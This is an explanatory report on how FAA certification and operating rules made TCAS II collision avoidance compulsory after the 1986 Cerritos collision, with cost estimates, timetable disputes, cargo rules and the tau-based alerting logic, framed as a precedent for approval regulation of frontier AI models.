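# How aircraft certification fixed design choices: collision avoidance, twin-engine rules and the question for AI

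## How an aircraft gets permission to fly

Aircraft certification is the system of government approvals that an aircraft, its manufacturer and its operator must hold before the aircraft may carry paying passengers. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these approvals, and other countries have their own authorities. The approvals exist for safety, but because they are mandatory, they also let an authority settle design questions for a whole industry, even though manufacturers compete with one another and their customers fly all over the world. For example, an authority can decide what warning device a cockpit must contain, or how reliable an engine must be before a twin-engine aircraft may cross an ocean.

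*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), draws mainly on the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft. It uses the term "approval regulation" for any scheme in which a firm cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on test evidence. Aviation has used such a scheme for decades.

### The certificates, in order

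A new aircraft first flies under an experimental certificate. The manufacturer needs one because it has to fly the aircraft to find out whether it meets the rules. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), limits these certificates to certain purposes, such as research and development, flights to show compliance, crew training and market surveys. The applicant states the purpose, the approximate number of flights and the areas they will cover. A certificate for research or compliance flights lasts at most three years before it needs renewal.

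The next step is the type certificate, the regulator's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) requires the FAA to issue one once it finds that the product's design, manufacture and performance are sound and meet its regulations and minimum standards. The applicant submits drawings, calculations and test reports, and flies the tests that the FAA considers necessary. To show that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable, those tests must include at least 300 hours of flying if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The FAA may inspect anything and run tests itself, but in practice it delegates part of the checking to engineers at the manufacturers. The crashes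 of Boeing's 737 MAX brought this arrangement into dispute.

The rules leave the FAA some room for judgement. It can accept a design that does not comply with an airworthiness rule if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. When the existing rules do not cover a novel feature, it writes "special conditions" for that product. The type certificate it issues, however, approves only one exact design. It covers the drawings and specifications that define the configuration, and the materials, dimensions and manufacturing processes that give the structure its strength. Even a company with an excellent safety record needs a new approval for its next design.

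A factory can build a sound design badly, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, normally within six months of the type certificate. To get it, the company must run a quality system that controls its suppliers, manufacturing processes and inspections. The system must normally include a flight test of every aircraft the company builds.

Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The registered owner applies, and the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Under the eCFR, a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate needs no further proof, although the FAA may inspect it. The certificate passes to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. It stays in force only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules, so an owner who installs an unapproved device risks losing the right to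 fly the aircraft.

Finally, the airline needs its own permission. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* includes air carrier operating certificates among those the FAA may issue, and an airline's operations specifications record what it may do. An airline can own an airworthy aircraft and still lack permission to fly it on a given route. For ETOPS (extended operations, meaning flights beyond a set flying time from an adequate airport), the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes two approvals, one for the airframe-engine combination and another for the airline that will fly it.

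Each of these certificates is a chokepoint, where one authority can refuse permission that every maker or operator needs. The certificates also depend on one another. An aircraft can get an airworthiness certificate only if it conforms to a type certificate, and an airline needs airworthy aircraft to operate.

### Rules for the manufacturer and rules for the airline

A rule can reach the design of an aircraft by two routes, and they work at very different speeds.

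A design rule binds the manufacturer, which must generally meet the airworthiness requirements in force on the date it applies for a type certificate. A new design rule therefore normally applies only to new designs, and because manufacturers build successful airliners for decades, the fleet may take a generation to catch up. The FAA can apply a rule to older designs, but it has to say so expressly. It refuses an airworthiness certificate to any transport aircraft built after 16 October 1987 that lacks the emergency exits specified in a later rule, however old the design. In 2001 it went further and gave the holders of type certificates for most turbine-powered airliners, back to designs approved in 1958, until December 2002 to review their fuel tanks for ignition hazards and develop any design changes the current rules required.

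An operating rule governs how an airline may fly an aircraft, and it need not mention the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Collision avoidance system* is an example. From 1 January 2005, it required an airline's turbine-powered aeroplanes of more than 33,000 pounds to carry a transponder of a specified class and an approved collision-avoidance unit such as TCAS II. The transponder is a radio that answers interrogations with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The collision-avoidance unit interrogates nearby transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens.

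That rule does not require manufacturers to do anything, but they fit the equipment because airlines will not buy aircraft that lack the equipment they need to fly them. The rule applies to every aircraft the airline flies from the stated date, however old the design. An operating rule is much the quicker way to make a device standard across an industry, but it is also the more expensive, because somebody has to pay to install the device in thousands of aircraft that were not designed for it.

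### How technical detail enters the law

Collision avoidance shows how a short instruction in an act of Congress becomes a precise requirement for a piece of electronics.

The statute ranks highest. In 1987 Congress told the FAA to require TCAS II on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats; the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) reprints the passage. Next is the regulation, which the FAA writes and which has the force of law. Here the regulation is the operating rule just described, and it cites a technical standard order (TSO), TSO-C119. The eCFR defines a TSO as a minimum performance standard for a specified kind of article. A manufacturer whose article meets the standard can obtain an authorization that approves both the design and its production.

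The engineering detail is usually one level further down, in a minimum performance standard drafted by an industry committee. Equipment must meet this standard before the regulator approves it. For TCAS II, the standard was DO-185, drafted by a committee of RTCA, then the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics. The FAA depended closely on this document. When RTCA had not finished its sixth set of changes in time in 1989, the FAA pointed the TSO to a report of its own for the missing material and promised to substitute the committee's text once RTCA had approved it. Through this series of references, a working group of engineers can settle a detail that binds every large airline in the country but that very few legislators will ever have read.

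Advisory circulars describe how the FAA expects applicants to show compliance, but they are not binding. One such circular, for collision avoidance, is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017). In its 2008 ETOPS circular, the FAA uses "must" only when it repeats a regulation, and "should" or "may" for a method that is acceptable but not the only one. An applicant who uses a different method has to persuade the FAA that it is as good, so most engineers working to a deadline would presumably rather follow the circular.

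### Changing aircraft already in service

A TSO authorization lets a company make a device but does not let anyone install it in an aircraft. According to FAA (2012) guidance, complying with a TSO cannot assure that the installation will meet airworthiness requirements, because a unit that works in bench tests may still draw too much power or have its antenna in the wrong place.

For a retrofit, the installer usually needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a major change to an existing design. It consists of the approval of the change plus the original type certificate. Anyone may apply, including a company that had no part in designing the aircraft. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reinvestigate nearly the whole aircraft, the applicant needs a new type certificate instead.

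When airlines began to install TCAS II, they needed a separate supplemental certificate for each equipment maker's design on each type and model of aircraft. Three makers and twenty models, for example, could require as many as sixty certificates. The FAA told Congress that the variety of equipment, aircraft and airlines made it extremely difficult to complete certification within the 18 months that the statute allowed. Anyone who later wants to replace the device with a better one also needs a certificate for each combination of design and aircraft model.

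### How a national rule travels

The FAA applies operating rules to foreign airlines that fly to the United States. Its 1989 rule on collision avoidance covered them, and most of the non-American respondents objected. They objected less to the device than to the FAA requiring it before countries had agreed on specifications. Countries normally agree on these first through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, so that equipment from different countries works together and no airline has to carry two sets.

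ICAO was working on a standard through a panel of experts from 15 countries and four international organisations. The panel's draft would go to ICAO's Air Navigation Commission and Council and then into Annex 10, the part of ICAO's standards that covers this kind of equipment. The American participants included the FAA, the space agency NASA, industry groups and the FAA's two main contractors on TCAS. A country that has already built and tested a device has a great advantage on such a panel because its design is the one that exists. ICAO issues no certificates to airlines or manufacturers, and its members put its standards into effect through their own laws. ICAO also influences the FAA. When the FAA proposed changing its collision-avoidance rules in 2001, its reasons included an ICAO recommendation to equip all aeroplanes.

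Mutual recognition helps spread common requirements for whole aircraft, as ICAO standards do for equipment. The eCFR allows the FAA to issue a type certificate for an imported aircraft if the United States has an agreement with the country concerned and that country's authority certifies that it has examined and tested the product. The foreign authority may apply American requirements, or its own requirements plus any others the FAA thinks necessary for an equivalent level of safety. This spares the manufacturer a second full investigation. The FAA still controls American approval because it issues the certificate and can add conditions. A manufacturer that hopes to sell in several large markets has good reason to build one design that satisfies all of them, so one authority's requirement can end up in aircraft that never enter its territory.

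### Design standards, performance standards and lock-in

Suppose air traffic controllers need to know the altitude of every aircraft near a busy airport. A performance standard would specify only the result, such as requiring each aircraft to report its altitude to the controller to the nearest hundred feet, and let the owner choose how to achieve it. A design standard would specify the device or method, such as requiring each aircraft to carry a Mode C transponder, which automatically replies to radar signals with the altitude in hundred-foot steps. In 1988 the FAA chose a design standard for airspace around major airports and above 10,000 feet.

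There was a good reason to prescribe the format. Radars and other aircraft can read a transponder's reply only if it is in a format they recognize, and the FAA explained that TCAS II gets the altitude of other aircraft only from their transponders. When machines have to read one another's signals, a rule that lets each manufacturer choose its own method may defeat the purpose.

The drawback is lock-in, the state in which a design stays in use because changing it would cost too much or need too many parties to move together. If an airline replaced its transponders with a better but incompatible radio, controllers and other airlines' collision-avoidance units would no longer receive its aircraft's altitude. The aircraft would be less safe despite the better equipment, so nobody can sensibly switch first. The term "minimum performance standard" can obscure this, because such a standard may prescribe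 methods as well as results. The one for TCAS II covers how two units coordinate their manoeuvres, which every manufacturer has to implement in the same way.

Certification produces some lock-in even where machines do not communicate with one another. A manufacturer that modifies an old design must in principle meet current rules, but the eCFR allows it to use earlier ones for changes that the FAA does not consider significant, for parts that the change does not affect, or where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. If the FAA revises or cancels a TSO, a company that already holds an authorization may keep making articles to the old version. These provisions are reasonable because every improvement would otherwise be very expensive to certify. They also make an old approval valuable and give its holder a reason to modify an existing design instead of starting a new one.

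In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress put the average age of a small American aeroplane at 40 years and blamed regulatory barriers for a lack of innovation. Congress was justifying its own bill, and its findings don't establish the cause. They also mention a yearly loss of 10,000 active private pilots, which would have hurt sales under any rules. The act required the FAA to replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones by the end of 2015. Manufacturers would still need to know what the FAA would accept, so the act moved the detail out of the regulation and back to a committee, telling the agency to use consensus standards, written by private standards bodies, to explain how specific designs could meet the broad objectives.

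## How collision avoidance became compulsory after Cerritos

The rule requiring TCAS II in airliners came more than thirty years after the airline industry began looking for a collision avoidance device. The industry's first concerted effort followed a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. Nobody could require a device until someone had settled how one aircraft would detect another.

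### Rival systems and the choice of transponders

Between 1955 and 1965, several companies, including McDonnell Douglas, Minneapolis Honeywell and RCA, each produced a collision-avoidance system. Each system worked only if both aircraft carried identical equipment. *Collision of Aeronaves de Mexico* (1987), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Cerritos accident, describes this history.

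Early collision avoidance systems worked only if both aircraft carried the same one, so the first airline to buy one would have gained no protection. If one aircraft in ten later carried the same system, it would work in roughly one encounter in ten. It would not work with a competitor's system, and owners of light aircraft would have had to buy one too. The FAA tested three of these systems between 1971 and 1975, after congressional hearings on collisions. It concluded that they gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic.

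Meanwhile, the FAA had created terminal control areas, blocks of airspace around the busiest airports that pilots could enter only with a controller's permission, and was adding ground computers that warned controllers of conflicts. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that these measures made air traffic control much more versatile than the airborne systems of the day. But the measures still depended on a controller noticing the danger and warning the pilots in time.

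The FAA's other line of research used transponders, which every airliner and military aircraft and most private aircraft already carried so that ground radar could identify them. A collision-avoidance unit could interrogate those transponders just as a radar station does. Engineers first demonstrated this beacon-based system in 1974. It immediately protected the first airline to install it from collisions with any aircraft that had a transponder, even if no other airline bought the unit.

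The early versions caused too much radio interference in crowded airspace, and fixing this required expensive coordinating equipment on the ground. In June 1981 J. Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, announced that the agency would concentrate on an improved air-to-air version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. TCAS was meant to work in dense traffic without ground equipment. The designers made each unit limit its transmissions according to the number of aircraft nearby, so that the units in an area would together cause no more than 2 percent interference. According to the FAA, interference stayed within that limit in a simulation of the traffic expected in 1995.

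TCAS could not detect an aircraft without a working transponder. James Pope, commenting on the FAA's proposed rule, wanted the agency to certify a rival unit that did not rely on transponders. He claimed that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS. The FAA replied that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had investigated his allegations twice and found them baseless. However, a unit that did not use transponders would have brought back the earlier problem of having to install it in both aircraft.

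There was still no market after that difficulty was solved. By 1986 the FAA had spent more than $50 million on research, but it was leaving adoption to manufacturers and airlines. An unnamed FAA official complained to the Los Angeles Times that no private company had come forward to develop and sell a product. An airline spokesman blamed problems with technology and funding. The commercial case may also have been weak, because collisions involving large airliners were so rare in American airspace that an airline could expect to fly for decades without one.

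### The collision of 31 August 1986

Aeroméxico flight 498, a DC-9 arriving from Tijuana, was descending towards Los Angeles under radar control. A single-engine Piper had taken off from Torrance, south of the city, for the mountain resort of Big Bear. Its pilot was flying under visual flight rules and was not talking to any controller. He strayed into the Los Angeles terminal control area without permission, apparently by mistake. The sky was clear, with visibility of 14 miles.

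The NTSB reconstructed the last minute from recorded radar data. The aircraft were three nautical miles apart at 11:51:17, two miles apart at 11:51:36 and one mile apart at 11:51:55. They collided at about 11:52:09 at roughly 6,560 feet. The Piper's engine knocked off the DC-9's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and the crew could no longer control the airliner. All 64 people on the DC-9 and all three in the Piper died. The wreckage fell on the suburb of Cerritos, where it destroyed five houses and killed 15 people, bringing the death toll to 82.

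Neither pilot took evasive action. The controller never warned flight 498 about the Piper. He testified that it was not on his screen, but a later reconstruction from the recorded data produced symbols for both aircraft. In that last minute he was also arranging a runway change for the airliner and dealing with another light aircraft that was about to enter the same airspace. Intrusions were common, and he said he might see anywhere from none to 15 in a shift.

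The NTSB found that the probable cause was the limits of the air traffic control system's procedures and automation. It listed the Piper's unauthorized entry as a contributing factor, along with the limits of "see and avoid", the principle that pilots watch for other aircraft. In 1989 a jury held the FAA and the Piper's pilot equally responsible and cleared the airline, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury Blames FAA, Small Plane Pilot for Cerritos Crash*.

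### Whether TCAS II would have prevented it

The Piper's transponder was working, but it had no altitude encoder, so it reported the aircraft's position without its altitude. TCAS II needs the other aircraft's altitude to issue a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend, or to refrain from doing so. Its other kind of warning, a traffic advisory, shows the crew where another aircraft is.

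The FAA re-created the geometry of the collision using TCAS III, a more advanced version under development that was also meant to recommend turns. An FAA manager testified that the choice of version made no difference, because neither version could issue a resolution advisory without the Piper's altitude. The equipment did give a steady traffic advisory, starting 30 to 40 seconds before the closest approach. According to the radar record, the two aircraft would have been about two nautical miles apart at that point.

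TCAS II alone might therefore have prevented the collision, but only if the crew had found the Piper and judged correctly how to avoid it. The manager thought the advisory would have been far better than anything a controller could normally provide, and the weather was good for a visual search. But seeing another aircraft does not guarantee avoiding it. *Time* reported that experts believed at least one of the pilots at Cerritos had probably seen the other aircraft. Before the 1978 San Diego collision, an airliner's crew lost sight of a light aircraft. They thought they had passed it and continued their approach, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172/ McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 and Piper PA-28-181*.

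If the Piper had carried an altitude encoder, TCAS II could have shown the DC-9's crew whether to climb or descend. The encoder would also have helped the controller. He could see on his screen when an aircraft was inside the terminal control area's boundaries on the map, but without an altitude he could not tell whether it was in the controlled airspace or below it. Five months after Cerritos, the crew of another Aeroméxico flight 498 reported a light aircraft crossing ahead of them in nearly the same place. The light aircraft's transponder also reported no altitude, and the controllers could not find the aircraft on their screen. It passed at a safe distance.

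The FAA already required altitude-reporting transponders inside the most important terminal control areas, but a pilot who did not intend to enter one did not have to buy the equipment. After Cerritos, an FAA task group proposed extending the requirement to aircraft within 30 nautical miles of the main airport in each such area. Congress then ordered a transponder rule in the same act that required TCAS II, and found that TCAS would succeed only to the degree that other aircraft used altitude-reporting transponders. The resulting Mode C rule of June 1988 applied within 30 nautical miles of the main airport, even outside the terminal control area.

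This companion rule also applied to aircraft that would never carry TCAS II. It would have mattered most at Cerritos, because even a perfect collision-avoidance unit in the airliner could not have obtained the Piper's altitude.

### From a voluntary device to a statute

The FAA's policy changed within a month of the collision. "We're going to force the issue," its administrator, Donald Engen, told reporters in September 1986, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*. The agency expected to equip about 3,000 aircraft at a cost of $50,000 to $100,000 each. The airlines' trade association supported a collision-avoidance system but wanted its faults fixed first, because a mistaken instruction might cause a collision.

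One argument for waiting was that many pilots preferred TCAS III, which could also direct turns, because they considered a turn safer than a climb or descent. Engen answered that TCAS III was at least two years away and that pilots would surely rather avoid a collision by climbing or descending than wait for it. Another FAA manager testified that he knew of no encounter that a vertical manoeuvre could not resolve. Engen's decision put the simpler version into regulation first.

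In August 1987 the FAA proposed a rule requiring large airliners to have TCAS II within three years. Four months later, on 30 December, Public Law 100-223 bound the agency to a similar timetable. Congress told the FAA to complete certification within 18 months and to have the system in passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats within another 30 months, by 30 December 1991. The law also required TCAS II to be upgradable to the TCAS III performance standards, which engineers had not finished writing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this requirement inappropriate.

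Congress had called for "certification" of TCAS II, a term that did not quite fit the FAA's system. The FAA approves such equipment against a standard rather than certifying it, and it may approve the standard before anyone has tested it in flight. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the term open to interpretation and took its purpose to be timely validation and approval. The FAA planned to meet the first deadline by completing simulations and flight tests of the standard, and to approve the installations later.

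The statute also limited the FAA's freedom to respond to objections. Half of the 70 comments on its proposal raised concerns about the timetable, and most asked it to wait for the results of airline trials. The FAA replied that it could not adopt later dates for aircraft with more than 30 seats because Congress had set the deadline. It did have discretion over smaller aircraft. It had proposed TCAS II for those with 20 to 30 seats, but the final rule of 10 January 1989 required only TCAS I, which warns pilots of traffic without telling them how to avoid it. Operators of turbine aircraft with 10 to 30 seats had until February 1995 to install it, partly because no manufacturer had yet built a TCAS I system.

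The rule also applied to foreign airlines, so it covered aircraft like the DC-9 at Cerritos, which belonged to a Mexican airline.

Some commenters argued that if the government designed TCAS and required airlines to use it, the government should protect the airlines from liability when the system failed. Others wanted immunity for pilots, whether they followed its instructions or ignored them. The FAA refused both requests. It considered TCAS similar to other required equipment and held that the pilot in command remained responsible for the aircraft.

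### Costs and expected benefits

By 1989 the estimated cost had grown well beyond the first figures. The FAA expected airlines to fit TCAS II to 3,365 existing aircraft and 3,100 new ones by 2003. It estimated that the equipment would cost $806 million in 1987 dollars. The total was $563 million after adding training and discounting at 10 percent a year.

The benefits were harder to estimate because there had been so few collisions. The FAA first used a model in which risk rises with the square of the traffic, which predicted four collisions involving large aircraft. It later decided that this model was too simple for the air traffic control system and replaced it with a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events in a period is λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!, where λ is the average number of events. Starting from two collisions in recent years, the FAA calculated a 60 percent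 probability of at least two more over 15 years and a 95 percent probability of no more than seven. An average of two gives the first result, but the second requires an average of about four. The FAA expected airline traffic to more than double, which may account for the higher average.

| Collisions avoided | Discounted benefit, $ million | Discounted cost of TCAS II, $ million | Cost per life saved, $ million |
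|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 207 | 563 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 310 | 563 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 414 | 563 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 517 | 563 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 621 | 563 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 724 | 563 | 0.71 |

On these figures, the rule's benefits covered its costs only if it prevented at least six collisions, near the top of the FAA's range. Even this comparison favored TCAS II, because it included the benefits of the altitude-reporting rule but almost none of that rule's costs. The FAA could not separate the benefits of the two rules. Airlines' aircraft already complied with the altitude rule, and the comparison left out what private owners would have to spend, because the FAA had evaluated that rule separately.

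The agency also argued that preventing collisions would protect public confidence, since passengers stop booking for a time after a widely reported one. This is plausible, but the agency put no dollar value on the benefit, so readers can't tell from the rule whether it was large enough to close the gap between costs and estimated benefits.

Congress had required the rule, so the cost-benefit calculation did not decide whether the FAA would issue it. An executive order normally barred federal agencies, so far as the law allowed, from issuing rules whose costs exceeded their benefits. The FAA explained that Congress had already made that judgement, and that the agency was publishing the estimates only to help people understand the rule's effects. An agency acting on its own authority would have found the rule much harder to justify.

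### The dispute over the timetable

The airlines had very little experience with the equipment they had to buy. Piedmont Airlines had tested a prototype that could not coordinate with another TCAS aircraft. United later ran a six-month trial of TCAS II on two aircraft, and in 2,066 flight hours the system issued 933 traffic advisories and 68 resolution advisories. United considered it highly desirable for routine use if engineers changed the logic to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

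In the trial equipment, if the other aircraft changed course after TCAS II had issued an instruction, the unit could mark its advice invalid and leave the crew without guidance. The FAA was already correcting this with a revised standard that allowed the unit to calculate another manoeuvre.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that TCAS II was ready for airlines to use, but it objected to introducing new technology across the whole fleet so quickly. Most airlines did not expect to receive their equipment until 1991. They might discover a fault that required major modifications only after they had finished installing it. Trials with a handful of aircraft could not show how controllers and pilots would behave when hundreds of aircraft were receiving instructions at once. Some airliners with electronic displays needed changes that nearly doubled the cost of installation, and nobody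 had established how the propellers and high wings of commuter aircraft would affect the signals.

It proposed equipping 15 to 30 percent of the fleet, or about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, during 1990 and studying the results. This would have protected some passengers earlier than the statute required and left time to correct the design before it went into the rest of the fleet.

In December 1989, Congress passed Public Law 101-236, which replaced the old timetable and required an operational evaluation. Gambarani (1990), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*, describes the amendment as a response to concerns about the schedule and the effect of so many TCAS units on air traffic control. The current text, section 44716 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, allows the FAA to extend the deadline for passenger aircraft by up to two years, which made December 1993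 the latest possible date. It also required the FAA to begin a one-year programme by the end of 1990 to collect information from equipped aircraft. Congress kept the mandate and the choice of device but gave engineers more time to find faults.

### Cargo aircraft and equivalent equipment

The seat threshold left out aircraft that carried only cargo, however large they were. In 1987 overnight cargo was a small business whose few aircraft flew mainly at night, and Congress did not consider them a significant risk to passenger flights. Cargo aircraft also got some protection without carrying TCAS II, because the system in a passenger aircraft could detect their transponders. This ability to detect unequipped aircraft helped the first airline that installed TCAS II, but it also gave cargo airlines a reason not to install it.

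By the end of the 1990s the cargo fleet had grown, and cargo aircraft had been involved in two near-collisions. The pilots' union at United Parcel Service (UPS) asked the FAA to require TCAS, and the NTSB also urged the FAA to act. The FAA was already preparing a proposal when Congress passed a law in April 2000 that required, by the end of 2002, collision-avoidance equipment on cargo aircraft weighing more than 15,000 kilograms (about 33,000 pounds). The law allowed an extension of up to two years.

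The FAA used the whole extension. Its final rule, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003), replaced the seat threshold with one based on weight and gave operators until 31 December 2004. Of the 465 comments on the proposal, 238 came from UPS pilots who supported it. Most of the resistance came from cargo airlines that wanted to install the units during scheduled heavy maintenance. The FAA considered phasing in the equipment, as it had for passenger aircraft, but it had found that method laborious. Large cargo aircraft did not have to carry the equipment until 17 years after Congress first required it for passenger aircraft.

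The 2000 statute also differed from the 1987 law by not requiring TCAS II by name. For cargo aircraft, it allowed any equipment that detects other aircraft from the cockpit, displays the traffic, gives the crew instructions for resolving a conflict and provides at least the same margin of safety as TCAS II. The FAA's 2003 rule therefore permitted an approved alternative.

The obvious alternative to TCAS was ADS-B, in which an aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position (ADS-B Out) and others can receive it (ADS-B In). UPS asked for a later deadline partly so that it could certify and install ADS-B equipment. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and others replied that ADS-B was not equivalent to TCAS because it did not tell pilots how to resolve a conflict. The Airline Pilots Association wanted any substitute to operate without ground equipment and to work with the TCAS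 units already in service. Another commenter feared that such a restrictive rule could prevent the development of better systems.

The equivalence clause changed the law more than it changed practice. It was closer to a performance standard than the 1987 law had been, and it let the FAA approve a new device for cargo aircraft without an amendment from Congress. But the device had to perform the functions of TCAS II and match its safety record. A manufacturer would have to pay to prove this, while an airline could buy TCAS II, which the FAA found to be available in sufficient numbers. Congress did not change the provision for passenger aircraft, which still names TCAS II.

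## How TCAS II works and what its standard fixes

About once a second, a TCAS II unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each one could collide with its own aircraft. If necessary, it tells the pilots what vertical speed to fly. The TCAS II standard sets out these calculations in detail, including how many seconds before a possible collision each warning should sound. Competing manufacturers therefore build the same avoidance logic.

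Suppose two jets, A and B, both carrying TCAS II, are flying towards each other at about 30,000 feet, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots, or roughly a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Jet A is level. Jet B is above it, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and will reach A's altitude just as they meet. This example leaves out many special conditions in the full TCAS II logic.

### Finding the other aircraft

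Jet A's unit transmits at 1030 megahertz and B's transponder replies at 1090 megahertz, the frequencies that ground radar also uses. The unit calculates B's distance from the signal's round-trip time, reads B's altitude from the reply, and estimates B's direction with a four-element antenna (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*).

Every aircraft with TCAS II has a Mode S transponder, a newer type with its own 24-bit address. B's transponder broadcasts this address once a second, so A's unit can send interrogations that only B will answer. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, the unit interrogates a distant aircraft every five seconds, increasing to every second when the crew may soon need a warning.

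Older transponders have no such address, and they answer every interrogation they detect. Each reply lasts about 20 microseconds, so replies from two aircraft overlap if their distances from the interrogating aircraft differ by less than 1.7 nautical miles. TCAS II separates the replies with a technique called whisper-shout. It starts with a weak interrogation that only some transponders detect, then raises the power in steps. Before each new step, it sends a pulse that silences most of the transponders that have just answered. It uses 24 steps in the forward direction.

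New transponders might have made this simpler, but Harman's *TCAS* (1989) describes a ground rule that the system had to work with existing transponders without any modification.

The unit must track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles, even with 24 aircraft within five miles of it. At 960 knots, B covers that distance in 52.5 seconds. The unit uses successive replies to calculate how fast B is approaching and descending. B reports its altitude in steps of 25 feet, and an older transponder would use steps of 100 feet. Because of these steps, the unit's estimate of vertical speed lags when an aircraft suddenly starts to climb or descend.

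### The tau test

TCAS II warns pilots according to time more than distance. The time is called tau, and the FAA credits the idea to John Morrell of the manufacturer Bendix. The unit calculates one tau for range and another for altitude:

- Range tau, in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots.
- Vertical tau, in seconds = 60 × altitude difference in feet ÷ vertical closing speed in feet per minute.

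At the altitude of jets A and B, the crew gets a traffic advisory at 48 seconds and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. At a closing speed of 960 knots, a range tau of 48 seconds corresponds to 12.8 nautical miles and one of 35 seconds to about 9.3. When the jets are 9.3 miles apart, B is still 1,750 feet above A, and at 3,000 feet per minute the vertical tau is also 35 seconds. Both tests are met, so A's unit treats B as a threat. At a closing speed of 200 knots, 35 seconds would correspond to less than two miles, so a fixed warning distance would alert fast jets too late or slow aircraft too early.

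Tau fails when two aircraft are close together but closing slowly. Two aircraft 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart and closing at 10 knots have a range tau of 36 seconds, just outside the 35-second limit, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore uses a modified tau that also triggers an advisory inside a minimum distance, called DMOD. DMOD makes almost no difference at high closing speeds and long distances. A fixed altitude threshold, ZTHR, serves the same purpose when the vertical closing speed is low.

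The FAA's booklet gives these thresholds for version 7.1, which the industry committee completed in 2008. In each pair, the first figure is for a traffic advisory and the second for a resolution advisory. The last column, ALIM, is the vertical separation a resolution advisory is meant to achieve.

| Own altitude, feet | Tau, seconds | DMOD, nautical miles | ZTHR, feet | ALIM, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
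| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 / none | 0.30 / none | 850 / none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 / 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 / 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 / 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 / 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

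Longer warning times protect a larger volume of air around the aircraft, but they also produce more alerts about traffic that would have passed safely. The thresholds are shorter near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. Engineers have adjusted this balance over the years. In 1989, the warning time for a resolution advisory was 20 seconds below 2,500 feet, 25 seconds up to about 10,000 feet and 30 seconds above that, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*.

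### Choosing climb or descend

At 48 seconds, A's crew hears "traffic, traffic" and sees B's symbol turn amber. They look for B and prepare to manoeuvre, but should not change course yet. Thirteen seconds later, with the jets 9.3 miles apart, A's unit has to choose a direction.

It calculates where A would be at the closest approach if it climbed and if it descended, while B kept going in a straight line. Both calculations assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that speed takes about 3 seconds and moves the aircraft about 40 feet. In the remaining 27 seconds it moves another 670 feet, for a total of about 710 feet, more than the logic's target of 600 feet at this altitude.

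In the lowest altitude band, with only 15 seconds available, the same manoeuvre gives about 210 feet of separation, short of the 300-foot target. One aircraft acting alone would reach that target only if the two were already going to miss each other by some distance.

Jet A would have about 710 feet of vertical separation from jet B whether it climbed or descended. But B starts above A, so A would cross B's altitude if it climbed. When both directions give enough separation, TCAS II selects the one that avoids crossing, even if crossing would give more. A's unit therefore selects a descent.

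The unit then sets the strength of the instruction by choosing the smallest change in vertical speed that gives the required separation. Telling A's crew not to climb would leave A level and in B's path, so the unit announces "descend, descend". A green arc on the vertical speed indicator marks the speeds to fly and a red arc marks those to avoid.

By the same calculation, B only has to descend more slowly. Limiting its descent to 2,000 feet per minute would leave about 480 feet between the aircraft, which is too little, but limiting it to 1,000 would leave about 930. Version 7.0 would have announced this as "adjust vertical speed, adjust", but some pilots responded to that phrase by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 instead announces "level off, level off", which is a stronger instruction than necessary but much harder to misunderstand.

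### Coordination and the pilot's response

If both units issued instructions to descend, following them could cause a collision. So when A's unit selects a descent, it sends B's unit a message restricting it to upward advisories, such as a climb or a slower descent. It repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts. B's unit sets the strength of its own advisory.

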